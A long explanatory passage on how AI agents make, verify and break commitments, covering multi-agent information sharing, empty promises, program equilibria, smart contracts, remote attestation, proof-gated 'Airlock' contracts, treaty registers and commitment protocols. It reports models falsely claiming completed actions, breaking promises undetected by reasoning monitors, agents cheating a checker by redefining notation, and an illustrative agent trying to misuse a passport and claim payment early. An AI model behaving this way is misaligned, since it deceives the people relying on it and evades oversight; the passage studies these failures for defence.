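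Private advice can also leave the defender worse off. In another of the paper's examples, the defender can guess an unknown fact or decline to guess. Knowing the answer raises its payoff by 1 whatever the attacker does. But an attacker that expects the defender to know the answer switches to a move that lowers the defender's payoff by 2. The defender therefore ends up with 2 instead of 3, even though the attacker never sees the advice.

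These constructed examples show that such harm is possible, but not how common it is. Disclosure doesn't cause it in the offer model, because uncommitted responders receive 0.3 whether or not their silence reveals that they are uncommitted. The harm can arise when parties with nothing favourable to prove were protected by the other side's uncertainty.

### Silence without a motive

Agents can also fail to share decisive information when they have the same goal and nothing to gain from secrecy. Psychologists study this with "hidden profile" tasks, in which the facts everyone knows point to the wrong answer, and the group can find the right one by sharing facts that only individual members know.

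*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) describes a task in which four agents choose among three places. All four know the same seven facts, and each also knows one critical fact that the others don't, such as that a fire is blocking the supply truck. When the researchers tested their tasks on human groups, accuracy before discussion was 12.5 per cent when the facts were divided among the members and 60.4 per cent when everyone had all of them. Discussion should close this gap, but a 2012 review of earlier studies, summarised in *Consilience* (2026), found that groups talk much more about what everyone already knows than about what only one member knows.

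Anthropic ran similar tests in August 2026 with groups of four agents, which discussed a decision such as whom to hire and then voted between two options. Each model took part in 400 episodes. Groups of Mythos 5 gave the better option a majority about 85 per cent of the time, while groups of the other models did so 17 to 36 per cent of the time. Four agents voting at random would do so 31 per cent of the time. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time, so the groups failed because of how they shared and used information, not because the decisions were difficult.

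Some agents never mentioned their private facts. Others mentioned them but didn't press the point once the group had reached a consensus. The same thing could happen to a commitment. Suppose four agents prepare a company's bid, and only one has read a contract that forbids deliveries before March. If that agent mentions the contract once and the others carry on, the company may promise a delivery in February. The customer would then be relying on a promise the company cannot keep, although no agent meant to hide the contract.

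Training agents to give more weight to a lone dissenter could help, but would make them easier to deceive. In a separate Anthropic test, an agent had to choose routes using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 per cent, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85 per cent. Anthropic warns that just making agents more trusting or more sceptical would fix one of these failures and worsen the other. An agent that hears of an unexpected commitment therefore needs some way to check it.

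## How an agent can prove what it is committed to

An agent's own statement is weak evidence of a commitment. The agent may promise something it can't do, or something it can do but later chooses not to.

*Empty Commitments* measured the first problem in October 2026. Five language models answered 293 requests for action after the conversation ends, such as a reminder to pay the rent tomorrow. In the most basic setup, the models had no tools, and nobody had told them that they run only when the user writes. The four small open-weight models, which anyone can download, failed in 45.9 per cent of their replies. In 37.2 per cent they promised something they couldn't do, and in 8.7 per cent they claimed to have done something they hadn't, such as saving a reminder. GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4 per cent, because it usually declined or explained how users could get the result themselves.

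GPT-6.1 Sol also judged all the replies, including its own, so its own result may be too favourable. On a sample of the small models' replies, it reported more failures than human reviewers did. Even if every such disagreement counts in their favour, the small models failed at least 31.5 per cent of the time.

Agents don't always use the right tool when they have it. With a scheduler available, the small models scheduled nothing for 7.6 per cent of the promises that needed it, and GPT-6.1 Sol scheduled nothing for 1.2 per cent. Telling the small models when they would run cut their failures to 25 per cent without tools, but made no difference with a scheduler. Software that checked each reply and made the model rewrite faulty ones worked better, lowering the failure rate by 42.5 percentage points without tools and 12.5 with a scheduler. But the rewrite only replaces an empty promise with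 an honest refusal, so the user still gets no reminder.

A counterpart that knew an agent's tools and settings could detect an impossible promise as soon as the agent made it. Promises that the agent could keep are harder to judge. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* tested nine leading models in six simple games where they could announce one action publicly and privately take another. They deviated in about 56.6 per cent of scenarios. Most of the models broke promises without mentioning it, so a monitor that searched their written reasoning for an admission would often find nothing.

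Stronger evidence has to come from something other than the agent's own statements. The table shows what an outsider can learn from four kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Does the commitment exist? | What is its content? | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable program | Only if the program shown is the one that runs | Yes, if the reader can work out what the code does | Not if the owner can replace it |
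| Smart contract | Yes | Yes, if its code is public | Yes, for the money it holds |
| Remote attestation | Yes, for the program on that machine | Only if the reader also has the code | Only while the machine keeps running that program |
| Proof before each action | Yes, for the parties to the contract | Yes, for the parties | Yes, for actions that must pass the check |

### Programs that read each other

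In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program can read the other's code before acting. In a program equilibrium, neither player can do better by submitting a different program.

In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as before, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Suppose both players submit this program: "If the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect." The texts match, so both cooperate and get 3. If one player submitted anything else, the other's program would defect and the player who switched would get at most 1, so neither player gains by switching.

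This solution is fragile because it compares the programs' code instead of their behaviour. If one developer adds a space or renames a variable, the code no longer matches and both players get 1. Two companies that write their agents separately would almost never produce identical code. Comparing what the programs do would be better, but as Lin and colleagues note, no general procedure can determine how every program will behave.

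They describe a sturdier program called FairBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate, although each one's choice depends on the other's:

1. Suppose there is a proof that both cooperate.
2. Each FairBot would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true.
3. These two steps prove that if "both cooperate" is provable, then it is true.
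4. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, says that any statement with this property is itself provable. In symbols, where □*P* means "*P* is provable", the theorem is □(□*P* → *P*) → □*P*.
5. A proof that both cooperate therefore exists, each FairBot finds it, and both cooperate.

Spaces and variable names no longer matter, because the proof is about what the programs do. Against a program that always defects, FairBot finds no proof and defects too. In practice, FairBot would have to stop searching at some point, so it might also defect against a willing partner whose code was too complicated to analyze in time.

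A program could instead simulate the other and copy its choice. If both do this, the simulations never end, but DiGiovanni and Clifton's remedy of sometimes cooperating unconditionally also works here. If each program cooperates unconditionally 1 per cent of the time, the chain of simulations ends after 100 steps on average. The last program in the chain always cooperates, and the others copy that choice. A player who always defects against such a program averages 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.04, well below the 3 it would get by cooperating.

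All these programs work only if each player actually runs the program it has shown. Like conditional disclosure, they also do not determine which deal to make, so two players can still submit programs that require different deals.

### Language models as readers of code

Few programs can prove theorems about each other, but a language model can read code and estimate what it will do. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave twelve models 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 87.6 per cent of the time. Its accuracy fell only to 84.2 per cent when the researchers replaced every name in the code with a random string, a change that would make exact matching fail.

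Newer models would presumably do better, but the test was easier than reading a hostile agent's code. It counts a program that cooperates for ten rounds and defects in the eleventh as cooperative. A reader that misjudges one program in eight also has only a noisy view of the commitment, as in Bagwell's example.

In a second experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs that played against each other. Each match had ten stages. In each stage, both agents submitted a program, and the two programs played ten rounds. Before writing its next program, each agent could read the code its opponent had just used. Some agents were told only to maximise their score. Others were told to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third group was allowed to use deception, including misleading code.

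Only the deceptive agents made much use of feints, programs written mainly to mislead the other side. They also tried most often to exploit weaknesses in the opponent's code, but they didn't score much more than their opponents. Every type of agent did best against the cooperative ones, which defended themselves well enough to limit their losses to the others.

However, readable code did not eliminate deception. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the scores to simulate a population in which successful types become more common. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and populations of deceptive agents were each stable. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid and can hurt each other by taking coins of the wrong colour, agents that simply maximised their score displaced both the cooperative and the deceptive agents.

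The programs examined each other's code most in the first stage. After that, the agents relied more on how earlier stages had gone. They could rewrite their programs after every stage, so each program bound its author for only ten rounds.

### Smart contracts

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, a shared ledger maintained by many computers. Its creator normally can't change it once it is running, which makes it much harder to replace than an ordinary program. On most blockchains, anyone can read the contract's code and see how much money it holds.

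Language-model agents can also negotiate contracts themselves. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), agents bargained while finding their way to a goal in a game. Enforced contracts could produce more cooperation than ordinary trading. Some contracts were written in code, while others were in everyday language and had to be interpreted when they were applied.

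A smart contract controls only what is on its blockchain. Suppose a supplier's agent deposits $10,000 in a contract that pays the customer if a delivery is late. The contract can transfer the deposit but can't deliver the goods, and someone has to report whether they arrived on time. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues warn in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (2023) that a fully credible commitment can still be carried out based on false information about the world.

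They also describe two problems within the blockchain. Whoever decides the order of transactions can see a commitment before it takes effect, simulate the consequences and insert a profitable transaction just ahead of it. An agent might also flood the network so that another agent's commitment doesn't arrive in time and stays hidden, even though its maker tried to publish it.

A blockchain can enforce an agent's commitment in two ways. One is to require a cryptographic proof that the agent ran the promised program. In 2023 this was feasible for neural networks about the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, but it made them run 10 to 20 times slower. The more common method is to watch for breaches and punish them. This fails when an agent can earn more from a single breach than it loses to the penalty, and Sun and colleagues cite an exploit of this kind that caused a $20 million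 loss.

A commitment that everyone can verify also makes threats more effective. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, study irrevocable commitments that can depend on each other, as smart contracts can. They use the example of the secret letters in which each new British prime minister tells submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. Suppose an enemy could read the letters and had already ordered its own submarines to attack if the letters called for retaliation. An order to retaliate would then provoke the attack it was meant to deter, so Britain would be better off if the enemy couldn't read the letters.

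Landis and Schwartzbach found a similar weakness in one of two published designs for escrow, an arrangement that holds a buyer's payment until the sale is complete. In the weaker design, a seller who commits first can force the buyer to dispute a delivery that arrived, which costs the buyer a deposit. In the other design, neither side gains by adding a commitment.

### Remote attestation

Remote attestation lets an outsider check that a particular machine is running a particular program. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the machine's owner can't read or alter. The processor computes a digital fingerprint of the program and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. The outsider checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the published code. If the signature is valid and the fingerprints match, the machine is running that code.

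Someone who doesn't understand the code learns little from a match. If the program is a neural network, an outsider knows which network is running but not what it will do. The check also depends on the manufacturer being honest and the processor resisting tampering.

### A proof for every action

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system called the Airlock, which runs the agent and requires a mathematical proof before every action that the contract governs. Outsiders don't have to understand or trust the agent, but they do have to trust the Airlock's software, including its proof checker, and the descriptions of how the agent's tools affect the world. They can inspect the Airlock's code and use remote attestation to confirm that the machine is running it.

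In their main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The family can't inspect the agency's agent. The contract sets three limits:

- The agent can commit at most €2,000, including fees.
- It can send the passport only to the designated consulate.
- It can book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

The agency earns €300 if its agent completes the task. The process works as follows:

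1. The parties write the contract in a formal language that a computer can check. Some requirements, such as whether a hotel is good enough, need judgement, so the parties choose a language model and a fixed prompt to supply the ratings.
2. Both parties use remote attestation to check the Airlock before signing, and tie the contract to that running copy.
3. The Airlock takes custody of the passport and the €300. The agency's agent runs inside it and can affect the outside world only through the tools listed in the contract.
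4. The Airlock starts the contract if it holds everything it needs and enough time remains. Otherwise, it returns what it holds and the contract is void.
5. The agent submits a proof with each action it wants to take. If the proof is valid, the Airlock carries out the action. If not, it does nothing and tells the agent why.
6. When the agent proves that it has booked all three nights and obtained the visa, the Airlock pays the agency without asking the family. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets its €300 back.

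The Airlock itself writes the statement that the agent has to prove. This matters because agents have cheated a similar system by redefining its notation, which turned a difficult statement into a trivial one. Let *C*(*s*) mean that situation *s* satisfies the contract, and let *D*(*s*, *s*′) mean that the proposed action could lead from *s* to *s*′, either while it is under way or once it is finished. For every *s* that satisfies the contract and fits what the agent can see, the agent must prove that

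*D*(*s*, *s*′) implies *C*(*s*′) for every *s*′.

It must also prove that the action could lead to at least one situation covered by the tool's description. Otherwise, an action the description didn't cover at all would pass automatically.

For the budget, the proof is arithmetic. If the agent has already committed €900, it can book another hotel for €1,100 but not for €1,200. A fixed cap of €600 a night would also protect the budget, but it would block a plan to spend €900 on the first night and €500 on each of the other two, even though the total is €1,900. Under the Airlock, the agent can follow any plan if it can prove that each step is safe.

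Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate the system with an agent that tries to cheat. The agent first tries to book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission, but the Airlock rejects the booking because the hotel has no rating. The agent asks for a rating and gets a 5, then asks again and gets the same recorded answer. It then books the Hotel Aurora, which has a rating of 8, for €900. An email that claims to be from the visa office asks for the passport to be sent to an unknown address. The agent tries to send it, and the Airlock refuses because the address isn't the consulate's. The Airlock also refuses when the agent claims its payment before the visa has come through. The Airlock doesn't have to detect the agent's motives or recognise the email as a trick to block these actions.

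A proof takes time to find, and the world may change in the meantime. The Airlock therefore checks the situation regularly, and the agent's proof must cover anything that could happen over a set number of these checks. If the agent takes longer than that, it needs a new proof.

### What the guarantees depend on

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's limits hold at every moment, whatever the agent tries. The Airlock pays the agency only if the agent has completed the task by the time the payment begins. If the contract has a deadline, the Airlock begins either the payment or the refund by then. A computer has checked the proofs, which rest on seven assumptions, none of them about the agent's intentions.

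| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The proof checker accepts only valid proofs | A bug lets through a booking that exceeds the budget |
| The tools' descriptions cover everything that can happen | A tool changes a record in a way that its description omits |
| The Airlock's own actions keep to the contract | It starts the refund too late to meet the deadline |
| The Airlock runs correctly | Someone changes the passport's recipient after the check |
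| The records match reality | A hotel cancels a room that the records show as booked |
| The contract covers what the parties care about | It requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates |
| The agent has no other way to act | It can log in to the agency's email account directly |

Remote attestation mainly supports the fourth assumption, by showing that the Airlock is running the right code. It can't show that a hotel will honour a booking. The system can confirm that a message came from the hotel, but not that it is true.

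The Airlock is better at preventing actions than at ensuring them. It can block any payment above $50,000 by a buyer's agent, but it can't guarantee that a supplier's agent delivers on time, because the agent may fail to act or to find the proofs it needs. An operator could build an automatic response into the Airlock's own routines, as with the refund, but its success would still depend on outside services. Ciliberto and colleagues haven't yet measured how often agents can find the proofs in time or what resources the whole process requires.

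The method also covers only one agent under one contract. Ciliberto and colleagues leave subcontracts and resource sharing between agents to a second paper. For now, two agents could each correctly prove that its contract requires it to take 60 of the same 100 units of computing time, even though they can't both do so.

### Proving that no other commitment exists

An agent can show that it has made one commitment and still have others. The supplier's deposit, for example, might also be pledged to other customers. To prove that it has no conflicting commitments, an agent would have to account for everything its operator has signed, every instruction it has received and every other copy of itself.

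Exclusive custody can solve this problem for some resources. Ciliberto and colleagues describe a payment account that only the Airlock can use, because the payment company rejects instructions from anyone else. The Airlock adds each instruction to a list before sending it, and nobody can delete or change an entry. The list therefore contains every instruction that the company could act on, so if an instruction isn't on the list, the Airlock hasn't sent it. A public register of commitments would offer less assurance, because it would contain only what people had chosen to enter.

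Suppose such an account holds $100,000 and the list shows instructions to pay up to $40,000, $25,000 and $15,000. At most $80,000 can leave the account under these instructions, so the other $20,000 is free to back a new promise. A customer offered a $30,000 deposit from this account can see that it isn't fully covered.

The order of the steps is essential because if the Airlock added payments to the list only when the receipts arrived, an instruction could be active but missing from the list. The account must also start with no outstanding instructions, since the list wouldn't show earlier ones. The payment company must never charge more than an instruction allows.

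Custody works best for things one party can control completely, such as money in an account or a key for signing documents, and works badly for information, because people can copy it. The travel agency's agent never sees the passport's contents, but that doesn't prove the family hasn't already sent a copy to someone else. Similarly, a country that opens one missile site to inspectors proves nothing about its other sites.

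Isolation gives a different kind of assurance. An agent that can act only through the Airlock may have made other promises, but it can't keep them by using the protected resources in ways that would break the contract. The customer doesn't need to know whether those promises exist, as long as the Airlock controls all the resources that matter. If the agent could also reach the resources directly, the Airlock would have to account for everything the agent might do with them. It might be unable to approve any action, because the agent could break the contract at any moment.

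Neither method reveals a secret commitment to refuse. For example, a buyer's agent inside an Airlock may have instructions to reject any deal worth less than $50,000 to its company. The agent can refuse without using a tool, so it doesn't have to prove anything, and the Airlock doesn't examine its reasoning. Hidden commitments of this kind cause conflict in the offer model.

A readable program would help in this case if remote attestation showed that it was running and that it alone made the decision. The supplier's agent could read the code and confirm that it contained no hidden minimum. This wouldn't work for an agent built on a neural network, because the supplier's agent couldn't interpret the network's parameters.

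Custody can also make some refusals irrelevant once the parties have signed a contract. In the travel example, the agency doesn't need to know whether the family's agent has secret orders to withhold the €300, because the Airlock pays without the family's approval. But custody can't help two agents that are still negotiating, since either can refuse to sign.

Designers can also structure a transaction so that extra commitments bring no advantage, as in the safer of the two escrow designs. Landis and Schwartzbach prove that if a design is safe in this sense when every party can make irrevocable commitments, it is also safe when only some can. A buyer therefore doesn't need to find out which of the others have this ability. Checking whether a design is safe is easy for two parties who can see each other's moves, but can be impractical for larger groups. The result assumes that each party sees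 earlier commitments before making its own, so it doesn't cover a conflicting commitment that an operator made by mistake and didn't disclose.

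## Public records, waiting periods and ways to limit the damage

Methods of proof help operators who want others to know about their agents' commitments. If an operator prefers secrecy, somebody else has to require disclosure. Governments have tried to require disclosure of treaties for about a century.

### Treaty registration

In January 1918, President Woodrow Wilson gave the US Congress a fourteen-point plan for ending the First World War and preventing another. The first point called for "Open covenants of peace, openly arrived at" and an end to private understandings between governments. He warned that secret covenants were "likely at some unlooked-for moment to upset the peace of the world" (National Archives, *President Woodrow Wilson's 14 Points (1918)*).

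Article 18 of the Covenant of the League of Nations (1919) turned this idea into law. Members had to register every new treaty with the League's secretariat, and a treaty was not binding until they did. But a government that intends to fight for a secret ally can do so without being legally bound to.

Article 102 of the United Nations Charter, adopted in 1945, also requires registration but has a weaker penalty. A state cannot invoke an unregistered treaty before any UN body, including the International Court of Justice. *Obligation to Register Treaties and International Agreements with the United Nations* calls this a "milder sanction" and says it is hard to see how to make states comply.

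An unregistered treaty remains valid, as the court confirmed in 1994 in a case between Qatar and Bahrain. A state can still rely on it before a tribunal outside the UN system, or suspend its own obligations if its partner breaks the treaty. The penalty therefore matters most to states that expect to need a UN court, and states are unlikely to use one to enforce a secret military alliance.

Secret agreements can also change the meaning of published ones, because international law requires courts to consider any later agreement between the parties about what a treaty means, even if it is unpublished. A government that has read every registered treaty may therefore still misjudge its neighbours. Russia could have done so in 1909 by relying on the published text of the alliance between Germany and Austria-Hungary.

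Registration also does not prove that a document binds anyone. The secretariat registers what members submit without judging its legal status, according to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretariat*.

Nobody can calculate what share of treaties states have kept secret, but Megan Donaldson's *The Survival of the Secret Treaty* uses foreign ministry archives to trace how the practice continued over the past century, even in liberal democracies. According to *The Substance of Secret Agreements and the Role of Government Lawyers*, government lawyers urged their governments to register treaties but also used their drafting skills to help keep some agreements secret. Some omissions are harmless, since a government may lack the staff to register everything. A treaty's absence from the register is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

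### Controls proposed for AI agents

Software could enforce something closer to the League's rule. A marketplace that holds its participants' money can refuse to carry out any payment commitment that isn't in its register. Like the Airlock, though, it can't detect a secret instruction to refuse certain offers.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe other controls in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report they wrote at Gradient Institute for the Australian government, which published it in August. They distinguish three settings: a single organisation running all the agents, several organisations sharing an environment under agreed rules, and open environments where no one is in charge. The controls in the table are mainly for shared environments.

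| Control | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Intent check | Both agents state the terms in a fixed format before either commits | They may understand the same word differently |
| Human approval | A person approves irreversible or high-value actions | It slows the agents down |
| Clearance period | A deal takes effect only after a cooling-off period | Somebody has to notice the problem in time |
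| Cancellation window | The parties can contest and undo a high-value deal | It works only at human speed |
| Transaction delay | A pause separates an agent's decision from its effect on the market | It also delays harmless trades |
| Shared log | Each organisation signs the record of its own agents' actions | A signature doesn't prove that the record is true |
| Reputation record | Agents can look up each other's past conduct | An agent can return under a new identity |

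Reid and colleagues give the example of a company that authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware. During several days of negotiations, the company realises it meant $10,000 and corrects the limit. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The seller's agent has no way of knowing that the price exceeds the limit. The company could have avoided the problem by making its agent check its authority again before closing the deal, and a clearance period would have given the company time to cancel.

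These controls are better at correcting unwanted agreements than at preventing unnecessary refusals. In the offer model, a deal fails because the buyer's agent has a hidden minimum and says no, so there is no agreement to clear or cancel. Selective disclosure, another of the report's proposals, could help by letting an agent prove one fact, such as having enough money for a purchase, without revealing its account balance. A buyer's agent could prove its minimum this way without showing the rest of its instructions, as long as the proof covers the instructions it is actually following.

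In open environments, an agent may not even know who it is dealing with. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million registered agents, but security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind them, or nearly 90 agents per person. Someone with that many agents could have them vouch for one another to create a false record of reliability. Reid and colleagues advise operators in such environments to assume that any counterpart may be hostile.

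The report sorts existing ideas by who could apply them. It doesn't measure how many failures they would prevent.

### Who may cancel an agent's promise

A record of commitments can mislead people if it doesn't show which ones are still in force. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied whether language models keep track of this themselves.

Wei and colleagues use scripted workplace chats in which a team member asks an AI assistant to do something once a condition holds, such as booking a room when the agenda is final. The assistant promises to do it, and later someone tells it not to. Under the rule they apply, only the person who received the promise, or someone authorised by that person or by the operator's policy, can cancel it. A manager has no automatic right to do so.

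The six models made two opposite mistakes. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, went ahead with its promise in 69 per cent of runs after the person it had promised told it directly to stop. It typically acknowledged the cancellation but no longer took it into account by the time the condition was met. Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6.1 Sol almost never went ahead after being told to stop. But when the operator had given them no policy on cancellations, they dropped the promise on a colleague's direct word in 89 and 83 per cent of runs, respectively.

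Five of the six models also obeyed a colleague who tried to revive a cancelled promise, each in at least two thirds of runs. The sixth, GPT-6.1 Sol, did so in 8 per cent.

Wei and colleagues then asked five of the models to keep a ledger of their promises and any changes to them. They left out GPT-6.1 Sol because it never carried out cancelled promises. In the table, "policy" means a paragraph explaining who may cancel a promise.

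| Model | Carried out a cancelled promise, no ledger | Same, with ledger | Ledger recorded an invalid cancellation, no policy | Same, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67% | 6% | 67% | 46% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4% | 0% | 77% | 1% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 53% | 4% | 84% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 24% | 85% | 68% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21% | 0% | 42% | 0% |

The ledger almost eliminated the first mistake in four of the five models. But without a policy, it made the second mistake worse, because the models wrote down invalid cancellations and then acted on them. Adding the ledger to a policy helped GPT-6 Luna most, raising the share of cases it handled correctly from 49 to 83 per cent. The other models improved by 4 to 10 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

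A record of commitments that leaves out cancellations can be worse than no record. When the researchers gave Gemma an accurate list of its promises and the people it had made them to, but didn't update the list after cancellations, it carried out cancelled promises 74 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent without the list. A useful register therefore has to show whether each commitment still stands and who changed it. The experiment used scripted office tasks, so it doesn't show how often agents would make these mistakes in real disputes between companies.

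### A waiting period before commitments bind

A waiting period can also keep two commitments from colliding. The Boomerang protocol is a proposal for agents that make commitments through a shared system, such as a blockchain or a powerful international body. It has three basic rules:

- The system records the time of each commitment. The commitment becomes binding only after a fixed waiting period, which nobody can shorten.
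- Before the period ends, each party submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw its commitment. It opens the decision afterwards.
- A party may make its decision depend on another party's decision only if its own waiting period ends later.

The seal is a code computed from the decision and some random text. Nobody can work out the decision from the code, but once the party reveals the decision and the text, anyone can check that they match the code. Anyone who learns a decision early may cancel the commitment, which discourages parties from revealing theirs to pressure an opponent.

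Suppose Nora and Emil play Chicken with the payoffs used earlier and a waiting period of one minute.

1. One second into the game, Nora commits to going straight. Her commitment will bind at 1:01.
2. A second later, before he has seen her commitment, Emil makes the same one. His will bind at 1:02.
3. Both commitments become visible during the minute. Nora seals a decision to keep hers. Emil seals a decision to withdraw his if she keeps hers.
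4. After both periods end, they open their decisions. Nora's commitment binds and Emil's lapses, so he swerves. She gets 10 and he gets −10, whereas two binding commitments would have given each of them −100.

Emil has good reason to make his decision conditional on Nora's. If she keeps her commitment, he withdraws his and gets −10 instead of −100. If she withdraws hers, he keeps his and gets 10, the same as he would without the condition.

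Nora can't see his decision, so she still takes a risk. Let *u* be the chance that Emil has decided to go straight whatever she does. Keeping her commitment gives her an average of 10(1 − *u*) − 100*u* = 10 − 110*u*. If she withdraws, Emil goes straight and she gets −10. She should keep her commitment if *u* is below 2/11, or about 18 per cent.

The timestamps help because they give the two drivers different roles. With the earlier escape clauses, each side hoped the other would withdraw. Under Boomerang, both know that only the later party can make its decision conditional, so they have an obvious way to settle who gives way. The waiting period must exceed the verification lag by enough time to notice that the commitments conflict.

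A fourth rule allows further bargaining. Suppose a driver who swerves alone lands in a ditch and loses 20, while both drivers get 0 if they both stop. If Nora keeps her commitment, she gets 10 and Emil gets −20. Emil could offer to stop and pay her 12 if she also stops, which would leave her with 12 and him with −12. He makes this offer as a new commitment, which Nora can accept or refuse, and allows her to withdraw her original one only if his offer becomes binding.

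### How parties could get round it

Emil could use a trusted proxy to make his decision believable before the deadline. He announces that he will go straight whatever happens, then gives the proxy his digital key and asks it to seal that decision. Because the proxy keeps the random text secret, nobody can prove what it sealed or use the right to cancel. But if the proxy is known for following instructions, Nora may believe the announcement. She should withdraw if she thinks it has more than an 18 per cent chance of being true, and Emil then wins even though he committed second. If she has hired a proxy too, they may crash.

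Emil could also commit outside the system by throwing away his real steering wheel. If he does so secretly, Nora sees only his later entry in the register, expects him to withdraw and keeps her own commitment. They crash, partly because the register made her more confident.

The protocol therefore works only if commitments made elsewhere are less convenient or less believable. Participants could punish anyone who uses another system, but each would prefer to leave the punishing to the others.

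A party might also refuse to withdraw because a reputation for ruthlessness would help it win later encounters. Making everyone anonymous would prevent this, but it would also remove the reputation records that Reid and colleagues recommend.

### Why visible commitments also strengthen threats

The main objection to such systems is that they reward threats and speed. In the Boomerang example, Nora wins because she is one second faster. Her demand is no fairer than Emil's, and an operator with a quicker connection could win every time.

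A slower party may prefer to have no system. If both drivers would otherwise choose at random, as in the third equilibrium of Chicken, each averages −1. Under Boomerang, a driver who commits first with probability *f* averages 10*f* − 10(1 − *f*) = 20*f* − 10, which is better than −1 only if *f* is above 0.45. An operator that expects to be first in only 30 per cent of encounters would average −4, so it would do better to stay out.

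A reliable commitment system can also make an otherwise empty threat believable, as the sewage contract did for the landowner. Suppose an attacker can do $50,000 of damage to a company, at a cost of $5,000 to itself, and demands $40,000 to hold off. If the attacker visibly binds itself to attack unless it is paid, the company loses less by paying.

A register could refuse to enforce threats, but it would need to distinguish them from ordinary bargaining. A buyer that commits to walking away unless the price falls is, like someone making a threat, promising to do something the other side won't like. Even if the register could tell the two apart, criminals could use another system.

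In Chicken, the two drivers lose a total of 200 if they crash, while a successful threat transfers 10 from one to the other. This favours visible commitments if the number of threats stays the same. But if threats become more profitable, people will make more of them, and some will meet opponents who have committed never to give in.

### Commitments not to attack

States can also use binding commitments to reassure each other. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers a future in which the United States is about to gain a huge military advantage from AI. A rival that feared for its survival might attack first. To prevent this, the United States could try to show that it would not use AI to threaten other countries' existence, even if it could.

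A penalty for breaking this promise might be large enough today but too small later. Suppose an aggressive government would gain 80 by breaking its promise and lose 100 in penalties, so it keeps its word. If AI raises the gain to 800, the same penalty no longer deters it. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They also describe a type shift problem, in which a government's aims change after it makes the promise, either because new leaders take over or power changes the current leaders.

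Spending money just to demonstrate good intentions doesn't solve either problem. An aggressive government has even more to gain than a peaceful one from avoiding an early attack, so it would spend the same amount and break its promise later.

Escrow is more promising because it gives the government something to lose. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy them. But the United States might gain more from an attack than the chips are worth, and it might be able to take them back by force.

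A stronger approach would be to remove the ability to attack, for instance by building weapons that can fire only in response to aggression. Rivals would have to verify that these limits worked and that there were no secret weapons without them. Proving that no secret weapons exist is as difficult as proving that an agent has no other commitments.

Patell and Guest consider these stronger measures speculative and far outside current policy. They are more hopeful about partial reassurance, because rivals won't be certain that the United States will gain such an advantage or want to abuse it. Several weaker measures together might persuade them not to attack.

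The paper only partly answers the objection because it is about reassurance rather than coercion. A device that can prevent a weapon from firing first might also be able to make it fire unless another country gives way. Patell and Guest raise a related concern that technology for permanently fixing an AI system's behaviour could lock in malicious principles as well as respect for other countries' sovereignty.

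### Honouring a simulated conflict

If commitments conflict despite precautions, safe Pareto improvements could limit the damage. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes one in which the parties bargain exactly as they otherwise would, but agree that if they fail to settle, they will simulate a war and honour the result instead of fighting.

Suppose two AIs have each committed to demanding 60 of 100 units of a resource. The first would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war. The winner would take everything, and each side would lose 20 units by fighting.

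| | First AI | Second AI |
|---|---|---|
| First wins a real war | 80 | −20 |
| First wins a simulated war | 100 | 0 |
| Second wins a real war | −20 | 80 |
| Second wins a simulated war | 0 | 100 |
| Average from a real war | 40 | 20 |
| Average from a simulated war | 60 | 40 |

Whoever wins, each side is 20 units better off than after a real war with the same winner. The stronger AI keeps its advantage, and the two don't have to agree on a fair division. However, they have to agree on a simulation, which could require secret information about their strengths and weaknesses.

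The AIs also have to bind themselves to the simulation's result in advance. Otherwise, if the second AI loses the simulation and gets nothing, it would do better by starting a real war, which would give it an average of 20. The fallback must also be part of the original commitments, because an AI that has bound itself to demand 60 in all circumstances can't accept less later.

A fallback can limit the damage from a conflict without preventing it. In the earlier example of an agent with a doomsday device, both sides could bargain as before but agree that, if bargaining failed, they would fight without using the device.

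Surrogate goals can limit the damage from threats. An AI's designer could give it a new goal that doesn't otherwise matter, such as preserving a certain digital token, and make it respond to threats against the token as it would to threats against its real interests. An opponent will then threaten the token instead if doing so is slightly more attractive. The AI is no more likely to give in than before, but if the opponent carries out the threat, only the token is lost.

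### When each side would agree

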